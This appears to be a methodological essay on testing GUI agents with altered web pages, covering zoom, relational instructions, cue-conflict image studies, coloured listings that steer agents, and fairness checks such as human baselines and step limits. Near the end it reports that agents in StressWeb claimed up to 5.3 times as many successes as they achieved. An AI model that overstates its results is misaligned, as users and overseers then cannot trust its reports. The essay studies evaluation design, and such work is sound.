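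They argue that the models have memorised where elements sit at the usual scale, and cite clicks that landed where the target had been before the zoom. That may well be part of it, but the test can't rule out that smaller targets are harder to hit. Zooming to 70% cuts the target's area roughly in half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so a slightly inaccurate click that used to land just inside the box can now land just outside it.

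Stronger models have trouble with small targets. *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets models crop and enlarge parts of a screenshot before choosing where to click. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of high-resolution professional software, this raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 74.8% to 87.9% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 57.4% to 82.3%. The system also supplies the positions of detected text and buttons, so not all of the gain came from enlargement. Still, the result suggests that models often recognise a control but click beside it.

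A variant at 130% zoom would help separate the two explanations. A model that relies on memorised positions should do worse on enlarged pages too, while one that merely clicks imprecisely should do better.

Relational instructions had a far larger effect than any change to the page. On the original pages, switching from a direct to a relational instruction lowered GTA1's score by 27 points, Qwen2.5-VL's by 42 and UI-TARS-1.5's by 56. Wang and colleagues checked these gaps with a test meant for two separate groups of items. McNemar's test would have been more suitable because the targets are the same, but with gaps this large the choice makes no practical difference. When UI-TARS-1.5 wrote out its reasoning, the gap narrowed from 63 points to 49, but GTA1 did worse with written reasoning under all conditions.

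The paired design rules out imprecise clicking as the main reason for these losses, since the models hit the same boxes at least 86% of the time when the instruction names the target. But a model could still have failed to find the landmark, misunderstood the direction, or chosen the right element and then produced the wrong coordinates, and the hit rate doesn't distinguish these failures. In one example of the last failure, a model was told to click the link to the left of "Side effects", correctly wrote that this was "Interactions", and then clicked a link on the right.

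### What the scores mean for the dispute over realism

The strangest pages caused many flips but little net loss, while a zoom setting that anyone can choose systematically harmed performance. The largest losses occurred on unaltered pages, with a common kind of request. Excluding every restyled page would remove only one significant result, so the main findings of GUI-Perturbed don't depend on the argument that diagnostic coverage matters more than photorealism.

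The pages' strange appearance also did not unfairly lower the scores by much, at least for these three models. If a model failed on odd pages simply because they were unlike anything in its training, we would expect restyling to lower its hit rate a lot, but the average loss was 1.2 points.

I don't put this more strongly because the reviewers removed the most unrealistic pages and each page received a random theme. Thick black outlines might make buttons easier to find while translucent panels make them harder, and averaging over the themes would hide both effects. Separate results for each theme would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only the average.

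The style variant is a poor fit for the colour example that Wang and colleagues use to defend unrealistic pages, because it changes both the styling and the order of elements. If a model starts missing the Submit button on such a page, the cause may be the button's new colour, its new position, or the new outlines around its neighbours. Isolating the effect of colour would require pages where only the colours change, and the relevant evidence comes from other experiments. The zoom variant is better than the style variant for telling weaknesses apart, although it still leaves two possible explanations.

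### Newer and larger models

Later studies have found that many other models also struggle with positional descriptions, though often less than these three. None of these studies ran GUI-Perturbed itself, and stronger models have come out since.

Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, collected 1,712 instructions for 100 elements on Windows screens, about 17 per element. The instructions describe an element by its appearance, position, context or a mix of these. OpenAI's Operator clicked outside the element's box for 13.5% of the instructions, UI-TARS-1.5 for 20.6%, and Qwen2.5-VL for 41.2%. A larger version of Qwen2.5-VL, with 32 billion parameters, missed 28.4%. When Jandial and colleagues only added spelling mistakes, synonyms or paraphrases to the clearest instructions, each of the four models missed less than 5%.

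UI-TARS-1.5 missed half as often as its ancestor Qwen2.5-VL in the Windows test, but did worse than Qwen2.5-VL on the relational instructions in GUI-Perturbed. GUI-Perturbed suggests that ordinary supervised training on screens may damage spatial reasoning. The results may differ because many instructions in the Windows test give visual details as well as position, and the models missed more often when an instruction relied on position alone. Still, the conflict is a reason not to rely on that suggestion.

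Rewording may matter more than the Windows test implies. In *BiGrounder*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) added three equivalent wordings to an existing benchmark's instruction for each of 564 elements. GPT-4o wrote the new wordings, and people then checked them. Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer but smaller relative of the models in GUI-Perturbed, found 73.4% of the elements with at least one wording but only 56.0% with all four, so success varied between wordings for 17.4% of the elements. The results probably differ from those of the Windows test because Jandial and colleagues reworded only their clearest instructions, which left the models some margin for error. As with other flip rates, some of this variation could have appeared even if the same wording had been repeated.

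The lowest scores for leading models come from Jahin and Parvez, who tested 19 models on 994 items. The items come in pairs that share a screenshot and a landmark but reverse the relation, for example from "left of" to "right of", which changes the correct target. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 31.3%, and GPT-5 scored 26.5%. Both scores are below the 35.0% that the weakest model in GUI-Perturbed scored with relational instructions.

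Between 60% and 92% of the clicks landed on neither of the two candidate elements, so these results don't show that the models misunderstand "left of". Among clicks that landed on a candidate, the models chose the correct one 82% to 90% of the time for left versus right, above versus below, nearest versus farthest, and first versus second. They did no better than chance only for inside versus outside and visible versus hidden. When Jahin and Parvez marked the two candidates on the screenshot, GPT-5's score rose from 30% to 87%.

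The team also shrank large screenshots before sending them to the commercial models, because the providers would have done so anyway. This must have made small targets harder to hit. More importantly, the items have no version that just names the target, so we can't compute the drop that Wang and colleagues measured. Fu and colleagues report a much smaller drop on a different benchmark, UI-Vision, where accuracy was 7.0 points lower with spatial instructions than with basic ones.

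The two studies also found opposite left-right biases. The models in GUI-Perturbed were better with "right" than with "left" or "above". In Jahin and Parvez's results, clicks that landed on a candidate were correct 97% of the time for "left of" but 72% for "right of". This reversal may have more to do with page layout or the particular models than with any general difficulty in telling left from right.

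There is less evidence on zoom. Jandial and colleagues placed their screenshots in a smaller window on a desktop background, an ordinary arrangement on a user's screen. Operator's miss rate rose from 13.5% to 33.1%, and UI-TARS-1.5's rose from 20.6% to 38.9%. This fits the zoom result, but the change adds clutter as well as shrinking the target.

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested complete agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 42 kinds of everyday interference, one of which imitates display scaling or browser zoom. The share of tasks that an agent completed at least once in three attempts fell by between 13.8% and 78.6% of its original value, depending on the agent. Interference clearly still affects agents running on newer models. But these figures combine zoom with pop-ups, delays and misleading labels, so they don't show whether displaying a page at 70% still causes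 errors in a leading model when nothing else is wrong with the page.

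## What a failure on an artificial page shows about a model's cues

Wang and colleagues attribute their three models' errors to what they call the white rectangle problem, named after the models' confusing the formula bar with the search bar. They think the models find elements by shape, position and colour rather than function. The hit rates alone don't establish this, because a miss doesn't show which feature of the page caused it.

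### From a changed answer to a cue

A cue is any feature of a page that could guide a model's choice, such as a button's colour, position or label. Cue reliance is dependence on a cue that shouldn't decide the answer. If the user says "click Submit", the label should decide and the colour shouldn't. The argument that an altered page can expose reliance on colour has three premises and a conclusion:

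1. The correct answer does not depend on the colours of the buttons.
2. The researcher changed only the colours.
3. The model's answer changed.
4. Therefore, the model's answer depended on colour.

Premises 2 and 3 are enough to show that the model depends on the cue. That dependence is a fault only if Premise 1 also holds, and it doesn't always. For example, if the user asks for "the red button", the model should respond to colour.

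A test of which cue a model follows doesn't need realistic pages, and ordinary pages are poor material for one because the colour and the correct answer usually go together on them. Suppose Submit is the only green button on 95 of every 100 ordinary forms. A model that always clicks the green button scores 95%. A model that reads labels but misreads 5% of them also scores 95%, so the two can't be distinguished by score. On copies of the forms where Submit is grey and Cancel is green, the colour-following model scores zero and the label-reading model still scores about 95%. The five exceptions among the ordinary forms would also separate the models, but five is a small sample, and forms with unusual colours are probably unusual in other ways.

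Premise 2 causes the most trouble in practice, because a new colour also changes the contrast between a label and its background. A model that misses a grey Submit button may be unable to read it. Premise 3 needs repeated runs to rule out chance. The location of the wrong clicks also helps explain the failure. If the model clicks the green Cancel button instead of Submit, it is following the colour, but if it clicks an empty margin, the new colours may only have confused it.

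A model may still use colour even if recolouring doesn't change its answer. It may use both label and colour, so that either can make up for the loss of the other. Colour could then mislead it on a page where the label is unclear.

### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

Critics often dismissed laboratory studies in psychology for lacking external validity, the extent to which a result holds outside the experiment. Douglas Mook gave the classic reply in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). He pointed out that many experimenters never intend to generalise from the laboratory to the world. They work out what should happen in the laboratory if a theory is true, then check whether it does. An artificial result can also be interesting because it shows what can happen, even if it rarely does.

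Harry Harlow's experiments with infant rhesus monkeys fit this description. The infants preferred an artificial mother made of soft cloth, which gave no milk, to one made of wire. No wild monkey has a mother of either kind, but the preference still suggests that feeding isn't the only reason infants become attached to their mothers.

Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, argues that imitating real life can spoil a test. Suppose a road is wet because either it rained or somebody washed it. Finding wet streets in a nearby town would settle little, even though they resemble the road, because somebody could have washed them too. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree are much better evidence of rain, although they look nothing like a road. An ordinary form with a green Submit button is like the nearby streets, since both explanations of the model's behaviour predict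 the same click.

*A New Way to Think About Internal and External Validity* argues that control and generality increase or decrease together in studies that emphasise an underlying theory, although people often describe them as a trade-off. This seems right for altered pages, since a test that fails to isolate colour produces no finding about colour that could apply to other pages.

Mook's defence supports the claim that colour can decide a model's click. It doesn't by itself support the warning from Wang and colleagues that an agent could break at the next redesign, because that is a prediction about real use. Mook accepts that artificiality sometimes strengthens a generalisation, when an effect appears despite conditions that ought to prevent it. For agents, this makes successes easier to generalise from than failures. An agent that finds Submit on a page with shuffled buttons and clashing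 colours will probably find it on a tidy one, but failing on the strange page doesn't show whether it would also fail on the tidy one.

### The cat with elephant skin

The best-known test that gave machines conflicting cues used photographs. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) were the standard image-recognition systems of the 2010s and were commonly thought to recognise objects by shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this view on networks trained with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. Ordinary photos can't show whether a network relies on shape or texture, because a cat in a photo has both the shape and the fur of a cat.

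Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture by turning objects into black silhouettes or line drawings. The networks did much worse than people, but the researchers recognised that this could mean either that the networks needed texture or that they failed on any image that looked very different from their training photos.

They therefore made hybrids with style transfer, a technique that repaints one image in the texture of another. The network ResNet-50 labelled a photo of a cat "tabby cat" with 71% confidence and a patch of elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 81%. Its top label for the same cat repainted with the skin's texture was "Indian elephant", with 64%.

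The full test had 1,280 hybrids in 16 categories, made only from source images that all four networks classified correctly. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. After the team retrained ResNet-50 on photos repainted in the styles of random paintings, it chose the shape 81% of the time, so the preference for texture came from the training data, not the network's design.

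Unlike the Submit button, a cat with elephant skin has no correct label, and the human participants were told that there was no right or wrong answer. The hybrids can therefore show which of two conflicting cues a network follows, but not that the network made an error or that it needs that cue.

### Does the winning cue matter when nothing conflicts?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue against inferring reliance from such a forced choice, because a network may follow a cue that is conspicuous in the test even if it depends more on something else in normal images. Texture was especially conspicuous in the hybrids because it filled the background as well as the object. It also brought along colours and bits of outline. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the 16 categories, which may have nudged them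 towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, instead of setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. They tested the networks and 20 people on 800 photos, 50 in each of 16 categories. They cut each photo into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt the overall shape. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up smaller parts. A smoothing filter reduced texture while keeping most edges, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered photos as a share of accuracy on the originals.

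| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (trained on images with text) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when the images' texture was smoothed but lost most of it when the shuffle broke up small parts. Burgert and colleagues conclude that older networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, and that better training reduces this dependence.

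The two treatments were not equally strong. By the team's measurements on ImageNet photos, nearly identical smoothing left 52% of the texture in place, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. This difference may explain some of the gap between 80% and 28%. The team reports broadly similar patterns in a second set of experiments with Gaussian blur, which leaves about 35% of the texture, so the difference in strength probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a photo cut into 36 shuffled squares is at least as strange as a cat with elephant skin. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the edges of the squares could themselves affect a network, and that some modern training methods alter images in similar ways.

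The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape. Much of what they called texture is close to what Burgert and colleagues call local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that depends more on small details than on the overall outline.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, find that networks mostly can't recognise the hybrids, which is a more basic problem. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all their usual labels, they named the shape in 4% of cases on average and the texture in 21%. When the scoring allowed only preselected labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. If we calculate shape's share of the shape and texture answers from these averages, it is 16% with all labels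 and 40% with the restricted set. The networks' apparent bias towards texture therefore depends heavily on which answers the researchers allow.

The share also doesn't measure how often a network recognises anything. Kim and colleagues point out that a network that names 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that names 80% and 20%. People had trouble with the hybrids too. Their agreement about the texture was 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.80 for new texture images that Kim and colleagues made.

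These criticisms apply to the Submit button. A page with a grey Submit and a green Cancel shows which cue the model follows when cues conflict, while a page with only grey buttons shows whether it can do without colour. If a model clicks Cancel on the first page but Submit on the second, colour can mislead it but it doesn't need colour. Testers should also report the share of clicks that land on Submit, on Cancel and on neither, because the ratio of Cancel to Submit clicks means little if most clicks miss both, as they did in Jahin and Parvez's test.

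### The off-range objection

Even if a test avoids all these problems and the model's clicks reliably follow colour on the altered pages, one objection remains. The model may use different cues on strange pages than on ordinary ones, so it may not rely on colour on ordinary pages.

A model might read labels on familiar-looking pages but follow colour when a page looks so odd that it has low confidence in its reading. On an ordinary page, it reads "Submit" and ignores the green. On the altered page, the odd colours make it switch to following colour, so it clicks the green Cancel button. All three premises are true, and so is the conclusion in the sense that changing the colours changed the answer. But colour played no part in the model's choice on the original page, and it wouldn't on other ordinary pages either.

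Chow would presumably reply that this is only a possibility. He holds that a difference alone isn't enough to doubt that a theory applies to a new situation, and that there must be a specific reason. That is a sensible rule, but there is such a reason in the case of image networks. The standard ResNet-50 in the study by Geirhos and colleagues had the correct label among its five best guesses for 92.9% of ordinary photos, but for only 16.4% of photos repainted in random artistic styles. A network that fails this often on repainted photos may well be doing something different from what it does on ordinary ones.

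The objection is weaker than it looks in one respect, because relying on colour does no harm on an ordinary page where colour and label agree. The harm comes on slightly unusual pages, such as a bank's new design with a green Cancel button. To forecast what will happen at the next redesign, the tester doesn't much need to know which cue the model uses on the most typical pages, but does need to know whether it also relies on colour on pages like the bank's.

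### Evidence that would answer it

One remedy is to change the page gradually from normal to strange, for example by fading the Submit button from green to grey in ten steps while Cancel fades from grey to green. If the hit rate starts to fall within the range of colours that real designers use, the page's strangeness can't explain the fall. A sudden collapse in the last few steps would fit the objection that the page had become too strange, but it would also fit a model that always clicks the greener of two buttons, so this test won't always identify the cause.

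With an open model, researchers can also record its internal activity on the recoloured page, copy the part that seems to represent the button's colour into a run on the ordinary page, and see whether the click moves. If it does, colour can influence the choice even when everything else about the page is normal. This evidence is limited because the edit may put the model in a state that it never reaches by itself. Outside researchers also can't run this test on commercial agents whose internals are closed.

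Finally, researchers can test the same cue on pages that people use. Psychologists often respond similarly to doubts about laboratory findings, running field studies to see whether the same causes operate outside the laboratory (Mitchell, 2012).

### Coloured backgrounds on real pages

*How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a field study of visual cues. Its test, VAF ("visual attribute factors"), uses saved copies of real web pages that list laptops on Amazon, headphones on eBay, hotels on Booking and Expedia, and news articles on NPR. On each page, the researchers altered only the first item in the list, changing its appearance but not its text or function. There were 48 variants in eight families, such as background colour, text colour, font, item size, blur and position. People reviewed the variants and removed those that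 broke the page.

Four agents then browsed each page by scrolling and clicking, 50 times per variant. Three ran on small open models, and the fourth was OpenAI's commercial computer-use model. The study measured the share of runs in which the agent clicked the altered item.

Coloured backgrounds raised this share by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Agents also clicked the item 12 points more often when it was shown at 120% of normal size than at 80%, and 20 points more often at 150% than at 80%. Text colour had little consistent effect. The next table gives each agent's average over the websites, with the background colour that attracted the most clicks.

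| Agent | Original page | Most effective background | Item moved to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | 26% | 36% (blue) | 11% |
| OpenAI's model | 36% | 50% (orange) | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 32% | 61% (green) | 12% |
| GLM-4.1V | 28% | 77% (green) | 3% |

Picking the best of several colours exaggerates the effect somewhat, but the overall average doesn't have this problem. It also comes from thousands of runs, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A more serious limit is that each website had only one target item, always the one that had started at the top.

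Agents differed widely in ways that the averages don't show. A purple background reduced GLM's clicks on the item from 28% to 6%, but raised those of OpenAI's model from 36% to 45%. Yu and colleagues describe fonts as a minor factor overall, but the five variants that attracted UI-TARS the most all changed the font or font size. It is therefore too simple to say that bright backgrounds attract agents, and a designer who tested only one agent could easily reach the wrong conclusion about another.

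The font-size results are also harder to interpret because the websites started with different sizes. Setting the text to 24 pixels enlarges eBay's 14-pixel titles by about 70% but shrinks NPR's, which are normally almost 29 pixels, so an average over the five sites combines an increase with a decrease. A step-by-step test should measure each change relative to the original page.

Blur shows why small steps are useful and how their results can be misread. When the whole item was blurred by one pixel, the share of runs in which OpenAI's model clicked it fell from 36% to 6%. At two and four pixels it was 3% and 2%. Almost the entire effect came with the mildest change, so a bizarre-looking page can't explain it. But blur also makes the price and description harder to read. The model may have avoided the item because it couldn't read it, which wouldn't show reliance on an irrelevant cue.

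### A preference is not an error

The agent's task in VAF was to find the best laptop, hotel or article on the page. Several items could be acceptable, and the test has no list of correct answers. If an agent clicks a laptop more often when its background is green, colour influenced the choice, because the laptop's specifications and price stayed the same. This doesn't show that the agent chose a bad laptop. Premises 2 and 3 of the argument hold, at least for click rates over many runs, but premise 1 doesn't apply because there is no single correct answer.

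The colour's influence is still a problem for anyone who wants the agent to compare laptops on their merits. A seller who could choose a listing's background might gain sales without offering a better product. Shops sometimes highlight an item for a relevant reason, such as a discount, and an agent may have learned to treat a coloured box as a sign of one, but the coloured listings in these tests had no discount.

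It is unclear from the agents' written reasoning how the colour worked. OpenAI's model mentioned the item in its reasoning in 79% of runs with a dark blue background, up from 65%, so the colour may have helped it notice the item. With a yellow background, GLM's clicks rose from 28% to 64%, but its mentions of the item fell from 41% to 33%. So for GLM at least, what the agent writes about the items is a poor guide to what makes it click.

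The result only partly answers the off-range objection. Visual cues unrelated to an item's merits can steer agents on pages that are almost entirely ordinary, so colour's influence isn't confined to bizarre screens. But the agents were largely free to choose. When an instruction names one element, as in "click Submit", the label may outweigh the colour almost every time. The small net loss from restyling in GUI-Perturbed fits this reading, although the two studies used different models and different changes.

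A small change to the instruction would connect the two kinds of test. Suppose the user asks for the cheapest laptop with 16 GB of memory, only one listing qualifies, and the researcher gives a different listing the green background. Clicking the green listing would then be an error as well as a preference, and the page would still look like one a shop might publish.

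## What makes an artificial test item fair

A click on the green listing should count against the agent only if the page showed the information needed to choose correctly. Suppose the program that adds the green background also accidentally hides the memory size of the only laptop that qualifies. The agent then picks another laptop, and the scoring script records an error that has nothing to do with colour.

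Fairness in this sense is separate from realism. A page with orange stripes and a tilted Buy button can be fair, because the right laptop is still there for anyone to find. An ordinary-looking shop page is unfair if the task is to buy a laptop that is sold out.

A failure is good evidence against the model if five conditions hold.

| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The task is still solvable | Complete it on the altered page, using only the actions available to the agent |
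| The correct answer is unchanged | Ask people who haven't seen the original page for the answer, or check it against the app's own records |
| Only one thing changed | Compare the code and screenshots of the two versions |
| People still succeed | Give the altered items to people who don't know the answers, and report their score |
| The step limit leaves room to recover | Count the failed runs that ended at the limit, then repeat them with a higher one |

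### Valid images with the wrong label

People who test image classifiers have studied the second condition closely. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) examined five programs that create images to make neural networks fail. Such a program might start from a photo of the house number 5 and alter it until the network no longer classifies it as a 5. The program then counts an error, on the assumption that the picture still shows a 5.

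Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels, which for house numbers means any digit. They distinguish this from realism, since a heavily edited photo of a dog may look extremely unrealistic but still be recognisable as an animal. Their study recruited 220 people online, and two of them looked at each image.

One of the programs, Sinvad, draws new house numbers with a generative model. The two people saw a digit in 90% of Sinvad's images, excluding those on which they disagreed, but only 9% of these valid images still showed a 5. In one image the 5 had become a 1, so a network that answers "1" is right, but the program counts it as a failure. Across all five programs, an average of 38% of the valid house numbers kept their original label, so most of the supposed failures to recognise a 5 came from images that no longer showed one. The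 problem was much smaller for photos of everyday objects, where each program preserved the label in at least 83% of valid images.

Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic filters, which reject images that look too different from the network's training data. The filters' verdicts matched people's 78% of the time, but some of the mistakes were systematic. The filters accepted at most 1% of the house numbers that a program called DeepJanus had redrawn in plain black and white, while people recognised a digit in 61%. The filters accepted all of Sinvad's pictures of everyday objects, but of the ten pictures on which people agreed with one another, they recognised only six. A filter for realism can therefore discard fair items and keep unfair ones.

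Altered web pages are easier to label than altered images because the editing program can track an element, such as the Submit button, through the page's code. The correct answer can still change if the instruction depends on the layout, so the GUI-Perturbed program generates its relational instructions only after altering the page.

### Impossible and trivial tasks

D'Oro and colleagues use three automatic checks to keep unsuitable combinations of data, theme and request out of DigiWorld.

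The coherence check ensures that material added for a task fits the records already in the account. For example, if the task needs a message from a colleague, the program picks a contact listed under work.

The feasibility check compares each request with each set of account data. A transfer of $200 requires a balance of at least $200, and a task about recent payments requires an account with some payments. An account can also have too many records, as when a task adds an address to an account that already holds the maximum number. The program derives some of these rules automatically. If a task's data refer to a room in the smart-home app, the program adds the rule that the account must contain at least one room.

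The triviality check runs the scoring script before the agent has done anything and discards the combination if the script reports success. Without this check, an agent that does nothing would get full marks if the task were to turn off the bedroom lamp and the lamp was already off.

All three checks concern the app's data. A theme that puts white text on a white background would pass them, although no one could read the screen. One successful run by any agent would show that a given combination is possible, but in the DigiWorld results that D'Oro and colleagues used for their simulations, about 68% of combinations had a success rate of zero. Most of these are probably just hard. Asking a few people to try a random sample of them would show whether some are impossible.

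### Changing one control at a time

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) addresses the third condition with six mock websites, including a bookstore and a rail ticket office, where a researcher can swap one control for another that does the same job. In one task, the agent must find a train on 4 October 2026. The original page has a pop-up calendar, where the agent can pick the day with one click. The altered page has the browser's built-in date field, where the agent must enter the date in the required format.

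The site logs the same event, such as "date selected" with the date, whichever control the agent uses. The scoring script reads only this log, so the correct outcome is the same for both versions by design. The benchmark has 65 original tasks and 87 altered copies. Of the copies, 82 change one setting, either a control or the colour theme, and the other five change three controls on the same screen.

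To measure how much a control matters, Emelyanov and colleagues define a sensitivity gap:

Δ(h, w) = EMS_h(D_w) − EMS_h(V_w)

Here h is the agent's software and w is the control. D_w is the set of original tasks that have copies with a different version of w, and V_w is the set of those copies. The event-match score (EMS) is the share of tasks whose log contains every required event. If an agent completes 80% of the originals and 60% of the copies, the gap is 20 points.

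The formula holds the agent's software fixed because differences between agent programs could easily hide the effect of a date field. The same model, GPT-5.6-luna, completed 59% of the benchmark's tasks with one program and 80% with another.

Emelyanov and colleagues warn that a large gap shows that the agent is sensitive to the control, but not why it failed. It may have misunderstood the task, or understood it but been unable to operate the date field. Swapping a control also changes the page's code, the number of actions needed and the position of other elements. A run that exceeds the time limit scores zero, so an agent could fail just because a control is slower to use. They recommend comparing the records of the paired runs to find the cause. They haven't reported any gaps yet, because their published results don't separate originals from copies.

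The formula can also give a misleading gap when tasks have different numbers of copies. In the released tasks, a hotel search can have three alternative date controls, but a rail booking has only two. Suppose an agent always completes one hotel task and always fails one rail task, whatever the date control. It scores 50% on the two originals and 60% on the five copies, a gap of −10 points, although the date control had no effect. An easy fix is to compare each copy with its own original and average the differences, which gives the correct answer of zero.

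### Easy for people

Even a carefully isolated change may make a page hard for people as well as agents. To check for this, researchers can measure a human baseline by testing people on the same altered items.

Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 short questions for language models, some with pictures. In one, the model must say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Reviewers approved the starting questions only if people could easily answer them without special knowledge and if a wrong answer from a leading model would look absurd. Each question requires a single reply, so a wrong answer can't be blamed on faulty clicks or step limits.

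The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. They averaged about 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. People find these questions easy, so the test probably isn't the cause of the inconsistency.

But the scores don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts, so they removed many of the easy questions that models reliably answer. Anyone who keeps only the altered web pages that make some agent fail has the same problem.

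Wang and colleagues filtered the GUI-Perturbed items by hand but report no human score. Manual review is a weaker check than having people take the test, because the reviewers could see the marked target and only had to judge whether a description such as "the button above Email" fit it. Someone taking the test has to find the button and may notice another that fits just as well. The reviewers' checks for ambiguity also suit instructions like "click Submit" better than instructions based on position.

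This leaves open how much of the 27-to-56-point drop with relational instructions is due to the models rather than to impossible items. GTA1 hit 65.8% of the relational targets on the original pages, so at most about 34% of the items can have been impossible, unless many of its hits were lucky. UI-TARS-1.5 missed 65%, so impossible items can account for at most slightly more than half of its misses.

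The same argument doesn't work for ambiguous items. If two buttons fit the description, GTA1 may have picked the one the program recorded as correct while UI-TARS-1.5 picked the other. The argument also puts no useful limit on how much of GTA1's own 27-point drop is due to bad items, because no model in the study did better. If people scored 98% with both types of instruction, the doubt would largely disappear. If they scored only 80% with relational instructions, the instructions could explain much of GTA1's drop.

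### A button that silently needs two clicks

StressWeb does report human scores, which were 100% on the clean sites and on all six altered versions. Bai and colleagues tested eight models on all 149 tasks in each of these versions. A script checked each task for milestones, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly. The human scores and the model scores below are the share of milestones passed, not the share of tasks completed.

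| Version of the sites | Average of eight models | GPT-5.2 | Steps per task, models | Steps per task, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 54% | 55.5% | 62 | 7.0 |
| Cluttered page code with decoy elements | 50% | 49.6% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Tilted, moved and resized elements | 46% | 49.1% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Actions that fail at random | 46% | 45.5% | 67 | 10.3 |
| Pop-ups | 43% | 39.8% | 73 | 9.7 |
| Double click required, page announces it | 31% | 29.0% | 87 | 7.8 |
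| Double click required, no announcement | 26% | 23.4% | 91 | 7.7 |

The hidden double click lowered scores by far the most. A single click on an affected button only selects it. GPT-5.2's score fell from 55.5% to 23.4%.

Bai and colleagues conclude from the human scores that the changes didn't make the tasks fundamentally harder, and that the models adapt badly. The scores show that people can complete the tasks, but the participants were computer science graduate students, who are probably better than most users at working out why a button does nothing. The paper also doesn't report how many participants there were.

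The step counts raise a further doubt about the double-click result. With random failures, each action has a 35% chance of doing nothing, so people should need about 1/0.65 = 1.54 attempts per action. Seven actions would take 10.8 steps, close to the 10.3 people took, so they apparently just retried. With the hidden double click, they took only 0.7 steps more than on the clean sites. Someone who had to discover the rule in every task would usually waste at least one click per task. People also needed no more steps without the announcement than with it.

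The most likely explanation is that the participants already knew the rule, perhaps from an earlier task. Bai and colleagues don't describe what the participants knew or the order in which they saw the sites. An agent's history covers only its current run, so the agent has to discover the rule every time. If the participants didn't have to, their 100% shows that the tasks are solvable once you know the rule, but it's a poor baseline for discovering it.

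Fairness also depends on the agent's controls. An agent that sends two single clicks as separate steps will usually leave too much time between them for the browser to register a double click. The published prompt abbreviates the list of available actions, so readers can't tell whether the full list included a double click. It probably did, since several models did better when the page stated the rule.

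Claude Opus 4.5 passed 55.0% of checkpoints on the clean sites, 28.9% when the rule was in force but unannounced, and 39.0% when it was announced on the page. The announcement therefore recovered about 10 of the 26 points lost. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about as much, but GLM-4.6V gained only 0.3 points. On average, the announcement recovered less than a fifth of the loss. Failures on the announced version are better evidence against the models than failures on the unannounced one, because an agent that reads the notice doesn't have to discover the rule. Most of the models either ignored the notice or failed to act on it reliably.

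### Running out of steps

Each run could last at most 100 steps. With the hidden double click, the models averaged between 82 and 98 steps, and GPT-5.2 averaged 95.7. For its average to be that high, no more than about 9% of its runs could have ended within 50 steps. So nearly all its runs were long, and some may have stopped just as the agent was recovering.

The step limit was 13 times the number of steps that people needed, but GPT-5.2 averaged 66 steps on the clean sites. That left it an average of 34 extra steps to notice the problem, find the rule and finish the task. The limit may also have lowered its score on the clean sites.

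A higher step limit wouldn't have made every run succeed. Under the hidden rule, 96% of runs contained the same action at least twice in a row, compared with 58% on the clean sites, and in one run the agent repeated an action 92 times. An agent stuck in such a loop would probably have wasted another hundred steps. Agents also claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved, and the limit can't have caused failures in runs that the agents ended themselves.

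On the other hand, long loops can't have been typical. Bai and colleagues counted 4,874 repeated actions under the hidden rule. If that total covers all eight models, it averages about four per run of 91 steps. The agents must have spent most of their steps on something else, perhaps on other ways of clicking the same button. With more time, some might have found the right way.

The published averages can't show how much of the drop is due to the limit. A second set of runs allowing 200 steps would give a good idea. If GPT-5.2's score stayed near 23%, the limit would matter little, whereas a rise to 40% would mean the original test had partly measured speed.

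### Is StressWeb realistic?

Bai and colleagues describe StressWeb's altered sites as realistic but don't show that they are. The paper's full title includes the phrase "realistic interaction variability", and they rate the benchmark as realistic in a table. They support this by citing research on shifting layouts, pop-ups and slow or failed responses, all of which occur on real sites. But they don't measure how often each problem occurs or how severe it usually is, and they report no ratings of realism from users.

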